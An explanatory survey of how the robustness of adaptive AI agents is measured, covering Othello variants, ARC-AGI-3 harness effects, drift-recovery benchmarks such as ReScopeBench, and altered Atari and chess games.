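# Measuring the robustness of adaptive agents across varied and combined environment changes

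## What it means for an adaptive agent to be robust

An adaptive agent is an AI system that adjusts its behaviour to its surroundings by exploring them, remembering earlier events or learning as it goes. It might be a program that plays board games, a simulated robot in a maze, or a language model that carries out tasks on a computer. People build such agents because nobody can list in advance every situation an agent will meet. An agent is robust, roughly, if it does well across many of those situations without failing badly in some of them. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, uses the word for agents that excel in the settings they were trained in and also generalise to varied settings they have never seen.

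Robustness is harder to measure than skill at one task. A chess rating describes performance under one set of rules on one kind of board. To measure robustness, an evaluator has to change the conditions and then interpret several results, which may conflict.

### One game, many environments

Othello is a convenient example because its rules are short. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then flip to that colour. A player with no such move passes. The game ends when neither player can move, and whoever has more discs wins.

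An environment is the world an agent acts in, including its layout, rules, goal and starting state. A run is one complete attempt by one agent in one environment. In Othello, a run consists of one game and any preparation the agent gets beforehand. A structural change alters the layout or organisation of the environment. For example, the board might shrink to 6×6, grow to 10×10 or contain blocked cells that neither player can use. A rule change alters what actions do, which actions players may take or what counts as winning. In Reverse Othello, for instance, the player with fewer discs wins. An environment is unseen if the evaluator withholds it from both the agent and its developers until the test.

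A strategy can be excellent in one of these environments and useless in another. Good Othello players prize the corners because a disc there can never be flipped. Programmers often write this knowledge down as a table with a value for every square. In the sample program that accompanies *The Othello AI Arena* (Kim, 2025), a corner on the ordinary board is worth +120, the squares beside it −20, and the square diagonally inside it −40, since a disc on that diagonal square tends to give the opponent the corner.

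Suppose a program relies on that table and never revises it. On a 6×6 board the general idea still holds, and Kim's sample program has a separate table for that size with the same pattern and smaller numbers. If the old table is aligned with the top left of a 10×10 board, three of its four corner bonuses fall on squares that aren't corners. In Reverse Othello, where the player with fewer discs wins, the table's values are backwards. The player can never get rid of a corner disc, so the better the program is at taking corners, the more likely it is to lose. Kim's sample program flips the sign of every value once it detects this rule.

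Training on many boards helps with some of this. Kim, Lee and Hwang (2025), in *Generalized Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Othello under Dynamic Board Constraints*, note that agents trained on one fixed board often fail when the size changes or some cells are blocked. They trained a single neural network on randomised boards instead. Against four simple rule-based opponents, it won 81.3% of games on the ordinary board and 75.0% on both a 6×6 board and an 8×8 board with four blocked cells. These win rates are similar, but the training had already covered both board sizes, and the rules never changed. The network played on every board without retraining, so the results are better evidence of broad preparation than of learning a new environment on arrival.

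### The Othello AI Arena

Kim designed the Arena, a benchmark that doubles as a university course exercise, to test adaptation more directly. Participants submit a program that has to write a strategy for each environment, which Kim calls a "stage". The program gets about 60 seconds to analyze each stage. In that time it can request the legal moves in a position, simulate a move and see the resulting board, or get a rough evaluation of a position. It isn't told which rules have changed, so it has to infer them from the results of simulated moves. It then returns a strategy, which has about 10 seconds of computing time for an entire game. If the program exceeds its time limit, it produces no strategy, and a strategy that exceeds its own limit forfeits the game. Kim's sample program uses the minute to play roughly 3,000 games against itself and record which squares appear in wins.

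Developers have about 30 days to prepare and can practise on three public stages: the ordinary board, a 6×6 board, and an 8×8 board with some blocked cells next to the corners. The evaluation uses private stages. Kim's variations include captures that pass over blocked cells, a turn rule that lets the player with fewer discs keep moving, reversed winning conditions and unusual starting positions. (A 2026 successor, *The Expanded Othello AI Arena*, crosses seven layouts with eight winning conditions.) On each stage, every strategy plays every other as both Black and White, and some built-in opponents also take part. A strategy's win rate therefore depends partly on who else has entered.

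Kim proposes five measures. Task performance is how well the strategy plays, measured by win rate, score difference and discs held at the end. Adaptation speed is how quickly the program finds an effective strategy, which Kim would judge from the first few games on a private stage. Efficiency is how the program uses its two time budgets. Generalisation compares results on the public and private stages. Adaptation robustness is consistent performance across varied, challenging stages, including ones that combine structural and rule changes.

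This last measure comes closest to the everyday meaning of a robust agent, but it is also the least worked out. Kim gives no formula for it, and does not give the weights used to combine all five measures into the final score. Anyone who wants to compute adaptation robustness therefore has to decide which stages to include, how to compare scores on small and large boards, whether a high average can make up for one very poor result, and how many games a reliable result requires.

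The results are also early. They come from pilot tests with prototype programs, and the full trial in Kim's course was still under way. The leaderboard Kim shows is for one of the public stages, the board with blocked cells near the corners, where the strategy from a prototype adaptive program beat some fixed strategies and lost to others. The more interesting observations for robustness are that fixed strategies seemed to decline more than adaptive ones between public and private stages, and that subtle rule changes seemed harder to adapt to than structural changes. Kim reports no figures for either, so they are better treated as hypotheses.

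The second one is at least plausible, because a blocked cell is visible on the board and a new capture rule isn't. Kim also watched one graduate student, a strong chess player with little experience of Othello, work through several stages. Within two games, the student noticed that a board with blocked cells that captures could jump over played more like the ordinary board than like the board it resembled. The student did worse with the altered turn rule, deciding that fast players earned extra turns when the extra turns went to whoever had fewer discs.

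### The score table

A measure of robustness starts from a table of every agent's score in every environment on every run. The table below is a small invented example, with a single run per environment and scores out of 100.

| Environment | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary 8×8 board | 100 | 70 |
| 6×6 board | 95 | 70 |
| 8×8 board with blocked cells | 90 | 65 |
| Blocked cells, captures pass over them | 15 | 60 |
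| Reverse Othello | 10 | 60 |

Agent A's best result is 100, its mean is 62 and its minimum is 10. Agent B's best result is 70, its mean is 65 and its minimum is 60. A's best result is much higher than B's, but B's mean is three points higher and its minimum is 50 points higher.

The numbers are all correct, but they measure different things. Someone who can choose the board may reasonably prefer A, while someone who has to send an agent into an unknown type of environment probably wants B. The mean also depends on which environments the evaluator happened to include. Without Reverse Othello, A's mean rises to 75 and B's to 66.25, so A moves ahead of B.

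A useful notion of robustness has to account for the level of an agent's scores as well as their spread. An agent that scored 20 in all five environments would be more consistent than either A or B, but it would perform too poorly for anyone to want it.

### Three meanings of consistency

Evaluators may call an agent "consistent", or use a similar word, if it gets the same result when it repeats a run in the same environment, if it gets similar results in different environments, or if it returns to its earlier level of performance after the environment changes partway through a run. An agent can have one of these properties without the others.

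Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency over repeated runs. They gave 15 language models five attempts at each task in two benchmarks, one of general assistant work and one of simulated customer service. A task's consistency is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Scores were low for all the models, which means that agents able to solve a task often failed it on some attempts.

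An agent that fails five times out of five also scores 1 on this formula, so one that lost every game of Reverse Othello would count as perfectly consistent. This is one reason to keep repeatability separate from robustness, as Rabanser and colleagues do. They calculate robustness as accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. Most models scored near 1 when the tools' format changed, such as when parameters were renamed or data fields reordered. But these changes leave the task and its logic the same, so they are much milder than a new rule about what counts as winning.

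Kim uses "adaptation robustness" to mean consistency across environments, which agent A lacks. In practice, judging that consistency depends on whether scores are repeatable. If B's 60 in Reverse Othello could as easily have been a 30 on another run, a table with one run per environment is little evidence of whether B performs consistently across environments.

Measuring recovery requires tracking an agent's performance over time after a change. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) had language models make a series of decisions under a hidden rule, which they could work out by testing cases of their own. Partway through, the rule changed without announcement. The change replaced one of the factors that mattered and reversed the effect of a second. On a scale where random choices average 0 and perfect ones score 100, the six models that had performed clearly above chance lost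 26.9 points on average in the first batch of decisions after the change. Over the last two batches, all six were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level.

The other two models in that experiment showed no significant drop because they had been close to chance all along. A single total per run would also have hidden what happened, since an agent whose performance drops and then recovers can finish with the same total as one that declines steadily. Some researchers use a separate term for recovery. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "resilience" for recovering from a disturbed state and "robustness" for reliable performance under continuing uncertainty, and includes examples of systems with either property but not the other.

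### The generalisation gap

One possible measure of robustness is the generalisation gap, which is an agent's performance on public environments, which its developers knew, minus its performance on private ones. It corresponds to Kim's generalisation measure. A large gap is a sign that developers may have tuned the agent to the public environments.

The gap between an agent's public and private averages does not measure robustness, however, because robustness also depends on how much the private scores differ from one another. Suppose the five environments in the table above were all private. If agent A had also averaged 62 on the public ones, its gap would be zero, even though it does very badly in two of the five private environments. If agent B had averaged 85 in public, its gap would be 20 points, even though none of its private scores is below 60.

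An agent's success rate can also fall only slightly because it was low to begin with. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a terminal. They took tasks that an agent had already solved and, without telling the agent, broke an assumption that the solution relied on, such as a certain folder being writable. The goal stayed the same and the task remained solvable. They call the resulting fall in success rate the adaptation gap. On tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 had a smaller gap than GPT-5.4-mini (14.3 points against 29.3), but it solved only 6.9% of the altered tasks, while GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.6%.

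High scores on the original tasks don't show that an agent is robust. On a different set of tasks, GPT-5.5 fell from 97.0% to 74.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 89.4% to 74.2%, so GPT-5.5's lead shrank from 7.6 points to 0.3. Singh and colleagues sensibly interpret the drop in success rate alongside both success rates.

Their design is better than comparing public and private stages because each altered task can be compared with its own original. The Arena's private stages can contain rule changes that none of its three public stages has. An agent may therefore do worse on the private stages because its developers overfitted to the public ones, or because the private stages are harder for every agent, and we can't tell which from the size of one agent's drop in performance. Comparing agents that face the same public and private stages helps somewhat. If fixed strategies do drop further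 than adaptive ones, as Kim's pilot tests suggest, harder stages are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

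## Fixing the agent, its learning budget and the moment of scoring

The word "agent" can mean a language model alone or the model together with its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Before running any tests, an evaluator has to decide which of these to test, how much the agent may learn about an environment, and when to score it. These choices can affect the score more than the changes to the environment that the evaluator wants to study.

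### A model or a complete system

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, consider two models that score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If both ran in the same harness, with the same prompts, memory and budget, the four-point difference is evidence about the models, at least in that harness. If each ran in a harness that its own developers had tuned, the difference is between two complete systems, and nobody can tell how much of it comes from the models.

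Zhu and colleagues call the line around what is being tested the "candidate boundary". The evaluator either fixes everything outside this boundary or varies it according to a plan made in advance. In a robustness test, the evaluator keeps the candidate the same and varies the conditions outside it as planned. Any difference that belongs to neither the candidate nor the plan is a confound.

Memory is the most worrying confound in evaluating adaptive agents. When an agent's history grows too long for the model to read at once, the harness has to drop, summarise or store some of it. The same model may succeed if the harness keeps a crucial observation and fail if the harness deletes it. An evaluator who overlooks the harness's effect may then conclude that the model can't adapt, when the harness had deleted information the model needed.

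### Learning budgets

A learning budget limits the time, trials, actions or tokens an agent may use to adapt. The Othello AI Arena gives an agent about 60 seconds to analyze each stage and starts scoring afterwards, so mistakes made during the analysis don't affect the score. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games, counts actions from the start of a game, including those used to find out what the controls do.

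Each kind of budget leaves some resource unlimited. A time limit favours agents that run on fast hardware. An action limit avoids that, but the technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) does not count reasoning steps or internal tool calls as actions, so an agent could think for an hour before every move without lowering its score. The Foundation therefore plots cost alongside the score.

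The evaluator also has to decide what an agent may carry from one environment to the next. One agent on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers report their own results, keeps its learned weights across games and levels. It scored 63.1% on the public games. By the twentieth game, such an agent has had much more practice than one that starts fresh each time, and its score in any one game may depend on the order of the games. This may reflect how people would use the agent, but its scores on different games are no longer separate tests of how it handles an unfamiliar environment.

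Agents also differ in how much of their budget they use. In AdaExploreBench, a benchmark whose hidden rules change partway through, each agent chooses how many test cases to try. Wang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash tried 113 distinct cases on average and scored 52.9, while Gemini-3.8-Flash tried 88 and scored 67.3. GPT-6 Luna tried 23 and scored 35.1. Agents that tried very few cases tended to score low, but beyond a certain point, which cases an agent tried seems to have mattered more than how many.

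### How ARC-AGI-3 scores an agent

An ARC-AGI-3 environment is a turn-based game on a 64×64 grid of coloured cells. Depending on the game, the agent can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or what counts as winning. The first level of each game is easy enough that random play sometimes solves it, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The Foundation published 25 games and kept 110 private, half for testing commercial models and half for its competition. It made the private games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

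The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). For each level the agent completes, the score is

*S* = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²),

where *a* is the number of actions the agent took and *h* is a human baseline. An unfinished level scores 0. To get the baseline, the Foundation had ten members of the public try each game for the first time. It ranked those who completed a level by their number of actions and took the upper-median person, such as the third of four or five.

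The published formulas differ in where they place the square. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* has it outside the minimum, which would allow a level score of 1.32, but the accompanying text gives the maximum as 115%. *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program, puts the square inside the minimum, as above. This version matches the stated maximum, which an agent reaches by using about 7% fewer actions than the human baseline.

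Squaring the ratio of baseline actions to the agent's actions penalizes inefficiency more heavily. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The Foundation squares the ratio because the first agent would otherwise get 50%, which the Foundation considers too generous to slow solutions.

A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, and can't exceed the weighted share of levels the agent completed. Suppose an agent uses as many actions as the baseline on the first two levels of a five-level game, twice as many on the third and half as many on the fourth, and never finishes the fifth. Its level scores are 1, 1, 0.25, 1.15 and 0. The weighted sum is 1 + 2 + 0.75 + 4.6 = 8.35, and dividing by 15, the sum of the weights, gives 55.7%. This is below the limit for completing four levels,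 which is 10/15, or 66.7%. The benchmark score is the unweighted average of all the game scores.

OpenAI estimated from the published logs of human games that the average tester would score 48% on the public set, rather than 100%. The baseline leaves out everyone who failed a level, and the square in the scoring formula lowers the scores of people who were slower.

To save money, the Foundation stops an agent on any level where it has used five times the baseline number of actions. It calls the effect on scores negligible, because an agent that needed more than that could earn at most 4% for the level. This is true of the level itself, but an agent has to finish each level to reach the next. An agent that needs six times the baseline on level 1 while it works out the controls, then matches the baseline on the other four levels, would score about 94% without the limit and 0 with it. Real agents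 are unlikely to be that uneven, but a limit on early actions can still hide slow learners that end up playing well, which a test of adaptation should reveal.

### The same model in different harnesses

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best commercial model scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. The Foundation gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, so that scores wouldn't reflect human ingenuity in building a harness for these games. It had evidence that such ingenuity doesn't transfer between games. With one hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but it scored 0% on another game with or without that harness.

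Later results are harder to explain in this way, because the harness had nothing to do with puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work the game out again on every turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

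OpenAI changed the settings to keep the model's reasoning and to summarise old material instead of deleting it. After this, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that standard settings without provider-specific features keep comparisons fair.

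ARC Prize has since published results for two harnesses. As ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines them, the Standard harness carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave these scores and total costs (rounded here to the nearest thousand dollars) on the semi-private games:

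| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

The headline comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% uses runs at different levels of reasoning effort. At the same level, the gap is between 36 and 60 points. In the table, raising effort from medium to maximum adds 24 points in the Standard harness but only 0.2 in the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none. A model that can keep what it has already worked out presumably needs less reasoning on each turn.

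TNW also corrected its coverage of the result. Like many others, it had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

The choice of harness also appears to have changed which model came first in the annual results ARC Prize released on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led in the Standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon with 49.8%. With a provider adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and Gemini 4 Argon 97.5%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46%. The list doesn't name the harness, but two of the three figures match the adapter scores. If Fable's is also an adapter score, then with adapters it trails GPT-6.2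 by about two points instead of leading by 11, and all three models are so close to the maximum that the benchmark can hardly distinguish them.

The Standard harness is useful for comparing models under shared conditions, though those conditions can still suit one model better than another. It also tests how well a model copes with losing much of its own thinking, which is an odd restriction for an agent meant to learn from experience. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games and is closer to how people use these models, so its score is better evidence of how well the deployed agent adapts.

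Results from harnesses built with the public games available need more caution. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% this way, against 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. But Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80 at a higher effort and kept the better score. For their 99% result, the rerun used a different model. This can only raise the average, and it is an even bigger problem for judging robustness because it replaces the low scores that a measure of robustness depends on.

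### Changes that arrive partway through

So far, each environment's rules have stayed fixed while the agent learned them. If a rule changes midway without warning, the agent has to notice that some of its knowledge is out of date. To measure how much the change lowers performance, the evaluator needs a baseline, since the later tasks might be harder even without the change.

Wang and colleagues made this comparison by running AdaExploreBench again without the rule change. Scores rose by 6.2 points on average. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained 14.7 points, GPT-6 Sol gained almost nothing, and the weakest models gained less than a point because they had learned too little to have much to lose. Agents normally see how well their earlier decisions turned out, but not the cases or the actions they chose. In a separate experiment that kept the rule change, letting agents see the cases and actions too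 raised scores by 9.4 points on average. What agents could remember therefore affected scores more than the rule change did.

*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied longer sequences of work. Its benchmark, ReScopeBench, has 18 simulated applications, including a railway ticket booking system and a file store. Each application presents 16, 24 or 32 tasks in a row, for a total of 352. Between one and three times per application, something changes without notice just before a task, making 26 changes in all. For example, one train service might replace another, or a discount might no longer apply to a type of ticket.

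Huang and colleagues ran each of 20 models through every application twice, with the same harness, tasks, tools, limits and changes. In one stream of tasks, the agent kept its notes, saved procedures and a searchable history from task to task. In the other, they cleared all of these after each task. Agents could learn within a task in both streams. The difference between the paired scores measures how much the retained experience helped, and it helped a lot. Gemini-4-Argon, the best model, averaged 81.1 out of 100 with retained experience and 25.9 without it.

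Retained experience is valuable here partly because lookups use much of a limited budget. In an application for correcting clinical-trial forms, agents had 17 units of work to make four corrections. Each correction took two units and each lookup took five, so an agent could make only one lookup and still finish. In one task, GPT-5.4 had already saved everything it needed but made three lookups, which left enough units for only one correction. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 used their notes, made no lookups and completed all four corrections. With an unlimited budget, the three agents might have received the same score.

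### Onset, update and recovery

Task scores alone can't show whether an agent has learned from a change. It may find a folder's new location, finish the task and leave the old location in its notes. Huang and colleagues therefore checked the notes as well as the results. They measured:

- **Drift-onset performance**, the average score on the first task that each change affects. An agent that notices the change during this task and corrects itself can still do well.
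- **Update coverage**, the percentage of the new facts that are correct in the agent's notes immediately after that task.
- **Recovery timeliness**, which depends on how soon the notes contain all the new facts and also everything that was correct before and still holds.

For recovery timeliness, let *L* be the number of tasks from the first affected one until the next change or the end of the stream. If the notes are first complete after task τ of those *L*, the score is 100(*L* − τ + 1)/*L*. If they are never complete, the score is 0. With eight tasks, an agent scores 100 if its notes are first complete after the first task, 75 if after the third and 12.5 if after the eighth. A drawback is that the same delay lowers the score less in a longer stretch. Completing the notes after the third of ten tasks scores 80, compared with 75 for the third of eight.

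| Model | All tasks | Drift onset | Update coverage | Recovery timeliness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini-4-Argon | 81.1 | 50.4 | 37.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.5 | 42.1 | 29.4 | 74.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.0 | 46.8 | 33.3 | 72.9 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.5 | 40.5 | 33.5 | 65.1 |

GPT-6 Astra ranks second of the 20 models in recovery timeliness but tenth in update coverage, while Gemini-3.8-Flash ranks ninth in recovery timeliness and second in update coverage. The ranks exaggerate this reversal. Only 4.2 points separate second place from tenth in update coverage, and each model went through each application only once with its experience retained. The two models' 9-point difference in recovery timeliness is more convincing, though it also lacks repeated runs. No model recorded even 38% of the new facts after the first affected task, which is a more solid finding.

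GPT-6 Astra also judged whether the notes, including its own, were correct. Huang and colleagues hid the models' names from it and repeated the judging with GPT-6.1 Sol, which agreed with Astra on about 99% of decisions. Both judges come from OpenAI, so they might share some errors. Ordinary programs scored the tasks.

To rule out the possibility that agents were slow to update because they had never learned the old facts, Huang and colleagues picked 487 cases in which the notes had been correct before the change. After the first affected task, the notes contained 21% of the replacement facts on average, and after the fourth they contained 65%. They kept about 90% of the facts that were still true, so agents had more trouble replacing outdated facts than keeping valid ones. Part of the delay comes from the order of the tasks, since an agent may not come across a new fact until a task requires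 it.

Recovery didn't always last. After becoming complete, the notes became incomplete again in about 10% of the cases that Huang and colleagues could follow for two more tasks. Recovery timeliness doesn't capture this because it records only the first success.

How quickly task performance recovered seemed to depend on the kind of change. Huang and colleagues measured how much better the agent performed in a stream of tasks with retained experience than in one without it. When resource locations or identifiers changed, this advantage fell by 36.0 points, but by the fourth affected task it was within 0.2 points of its earlier level. When the change affected which tools could complete an operation, the advantage fell by a similar 36.6 points and was still 8.7 points below its earlier level at the fourth task. Changes to the availability of resources, such as trains, caused the largest initial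 fall, 40.3 points.

The result for tools is based on only two changes, one in course registration and one in purchasing software, and the result for structure is based on four. The changes were in different applications, so the applications might explain the slower recovery, rather than the kind of change.

Rule changes are the largest group, with 11 of the 26, but Huang and colleagues show their effect on this advantage only as a curve on a chart, without stating the losses. They do the same for the two mixed changes, which combine more than one kind. Four applications provide some indirect evidence on rule changes. Each has exactly two changes, the first to structure or resources and the second to rules. Over the first four affected tasks, scores with retained experience averaged 55.9 after the first change and 62.2 after the second. This doesn't support the idea from Kim's pilot tests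 that rule changes are harder to adapt to. It is only weak evidence against it, though, because by the second change agents had more experience with the application and were doing different tasks.

### Turning an adaptation curve into a score

An agent's scores over successive tasks form an adaptation curve. A score table usually has one number per run, which can be calculated from the curve in several ways. The invented example below shows two agents' scores on the six tasks after a change. Both agents scored 80 before it.

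| Task after the change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent C | 60 | 60 | 65 | 65 | 70 | 70 |
| Agent D | 10 | 30 | 60 | 80 | 85 | 85 |

C scores much higher than D on first contact, with 60 against 10, but D reaches a higher final level, with 85 against 70. The area under the curve, which for equally spaced tasks amounts to the average score, is higher for C, at 65.0 against 58.3. Time to recover depends on the threshold the evaluator chooses. If recovery means returning to 90% of the earlier level, or 72 points, D recovers on the fourth task and C doesn't recover at all. If the threshold is 80%, or 64 points, C recovers on the third task, one task before D.

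The area also depends on the length of the test. If both agents stayed at their final level, C would remain ahead on average through the eighth task, and D would overtake it on the ninth. An evaluator who hasn't fixed the length in advance can therefore determine which agent wins by choosing when to stop.

The choice should depend on how people will use the agent. If one mistake after a change could do serious damage, first contact matters most, and D is a poor choice however well it plays later. If the environment changes rarely and early mistakes do little harm, the final level is more informative. For an agent that works continuously, a sensible default is the area measured over roughly the expected interval between changes. By that measure, C is the better agent if the environment changes every six tasks, and D is better if it changes every 20.

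Time to recover is easy to understand, but it needs a rule for runs that never recover. In ReScopeBench, the notes never became complete in 708 of the 2,340 cases (30%). An average over only the successful recoveries would exclude these cases, and an agent could improve its average by failing to recover where it would otherwise have recovered slowly. Huang and colleagues avoid this by scoring cases that never recover as 0.

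## Choosing the environment changes

After fixing the agent, its budget and when to score it, an evaluator has to choose how the environments will differ. A 20-point drop in score can mean different things depending on the change. The drop reflects a fault in the agent if the old way of solving the task still works, but if the task now needs a different solution, part of the drop may only reflect that the task is harder for any agent.

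### Six kinds of change

Othello can supply an example of each common kind of change.

| Kind of change | Example in Othello | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The discs are red and blue | Whether the agent relies on irrelevant details |
| Structure | The board is 6×6 | Whether it can apply familiar rules to a new layout |
| Rules | Captures pass over blocked cells | Whether it notices that moves have new effects |
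| Goal | The player with fewer discs wins | Whether it can abandon a strategy that served the old goal |
| Starting state | The first discs are in unusual places | Whether it depends on a memorised opening |
| Tool faults | The tool that lists legal moves sometimes fails | Whether it checks results and tries again |

A change of goal is a type of rule change, but counting it separately is useful because an agent may know what every move does and still pursue the old goal.

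Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, consider new appearances and starting conditions superficial if the rules and objectives stay the same. They want tests in which some of the rules, object properties or goals are hidden, so the agent has to work out how its environment operates. Such tests provide better evidence of adaptation, but a robustness evaluation needs the superficial changes too, because an agent that learns new games quickly may still fail when the background colour changes.

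Changes of the same kind can differ in whether the old solution still works. Blocking one cell in the middle of an Othello board's edge may hardly affect good play, while blocking all four corners removes the squares that good players want most. The most direct check is to take a solution that succeeds in the original environment and run it in the changed one. This test is fair only if the solution is general enough. A recording of button presses will fail if an enemy starts one step further left, even if the plan behind the presses is still sound.

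### Changes that leave the solution intact

Researchers had long known that game-playing agents do badly when a game changes, but the changed games were often harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) made the games easier instead. Their benchmark, HackAtari, has at least 224 variations of at least 33 Atari games, made by overwriting values in a game's memory while it runs. Agents trained on 200 million frames of an original game played its variations with no further training.

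They also ran an online study with more than 120 people, covering 15 games with one variation each. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes and then played the variation for 15 minutes. The table compares people's average scores with those of agents trained by PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method.

| Game and change | PPO, original | PPO, changed | People, original | People, changed |
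|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Boxing: the player's boxer is red | 99 | −1 | −2.8 | −0.9 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 391 | 4 | 8.4 | 10.3 |
| Freeway: the traffic has stopped | 31 | 8 | 17.7 | 35.8 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 | 0 | 460 | 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 7,225 | 357 | 997 | 674 |

The agents played most of the original games far better than these people did. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a road, so the game is almost trivial when the cars are stationary. People's scores doubled with this change, but the PPO agent's score fell by about three quarters. In Boxing, a new colour alone reduced the agent's score to the level of random play.

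People always played the variation last, so practice may account for some of their improvement. It could explain the small rise in Breakout, but is unlikely to explain the fivefold rise in Kangaroo. The agents were also at a disadvantage because, unlike people, they couldn't learn during the test. HackAtari therefore measures how well a fixed strategy carries over to a changed game, and gives little information about how quickly an agent could adapt if it were able to learn.

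The right solution can be ambiguous, as in Kangaroo. The player is a mother kangaroo who must climb to her joey while monkeys attack her, and the game gives points both for punching monkeys and for reaching the joey. Delfosse and colleagues report that agents favour fighting over the rescue. Removing the monkeys removes the points for punching them, which changes the highest-scoring strategy. If the aim is to rescue the joey, however, climbing to it still works and is now safer. A drop in performance is therefore a fault only relative to the intended goal, and the original scoring also rewarded the agent for fighting.

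Ms. Pac-Man is weaker evidence because people did worse too. Their performance fell by about a third, while the agent's fell by 95%. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that people were tired or had learned safe routes through the original maze. Either way, these results don't show that the new maze is easier.

Comparing agents with different inputs can help locate a fault. Some PPO agents received images that showed only the positions of objects. These agents scored 96 in Boxing whatever colour the boxer was, so the ordinary agent's problem there was perception. In Freeway, the same type of agent's score fell from 33 to 0 when the traffic stopped, which suggests that it had learned to rely on the cars' movement to cross.

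HackAtari can change only what a game keeps in memory. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds 45 Atari games as programs that researchers can edit directly, so they can also move the ladders in Kangaroo or penalise punching. Again, PPO agents mostly did worse after a change, including when the change made the game simpler.

This much freedom makes it easy to create a test that is hard to interpret. One JAXtari variation of Bank Heist paints the police cars red, and another deducts 500 points for destroying one with dynamite. A player can ignore the new colour, but one who relied on dynamite should now stop using it. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that some of their changes alter the objective, the difficulty or the best strategy. They recommend reporting changes to visuals, game dynamics and rewards separately, and distinguishing simplifications from harder variants.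 An overall average would mix an agent's faults with its reasonable responses to a harder game.

### Changes that require a new solution

When a rule changes, an evaluator should know how much of the old strategy remains useful. Chess variants are convenient for this because researchers can measure what good play consists of under each set of rules. In *EngineLab*, Gu and Yuan built chess-playing agents that weighted 11 strategic features in different ways. They played them against one another in seven variants and calculated each feature's Banzhaf power index, which measures how much adding the feature contributes across combinations of the others.

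The top-ranked feature differed in five of the seven variants, and six of the 11 features changed sign, so they were helpful under one set of rules and harmful under another. An agent that keeps its old priorities in such a variant may do worse than one with no priorities.

Gu and Yuan tested this by training a learning program in one variant, then having it start another with what it had learned. They ran all 42 ordered pairs of variants five times each. Earlier learning helped when the two variants were structurally similar, but reliably hurt when the earlier variant had an inverted objective. The program also found the best strategy ten times as often in some variants as in others, so the same number of rule changes can produce very different levels of difficulty.

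They also asked GPT-4o to predict the ranking of the features from a description of the rules. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.08 with the measured rankings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. GPT-4o was released in 2024, so this result is weak evidence about current models. The task is still useful because it separates knowing the new rules from working out what they imply for strategy.

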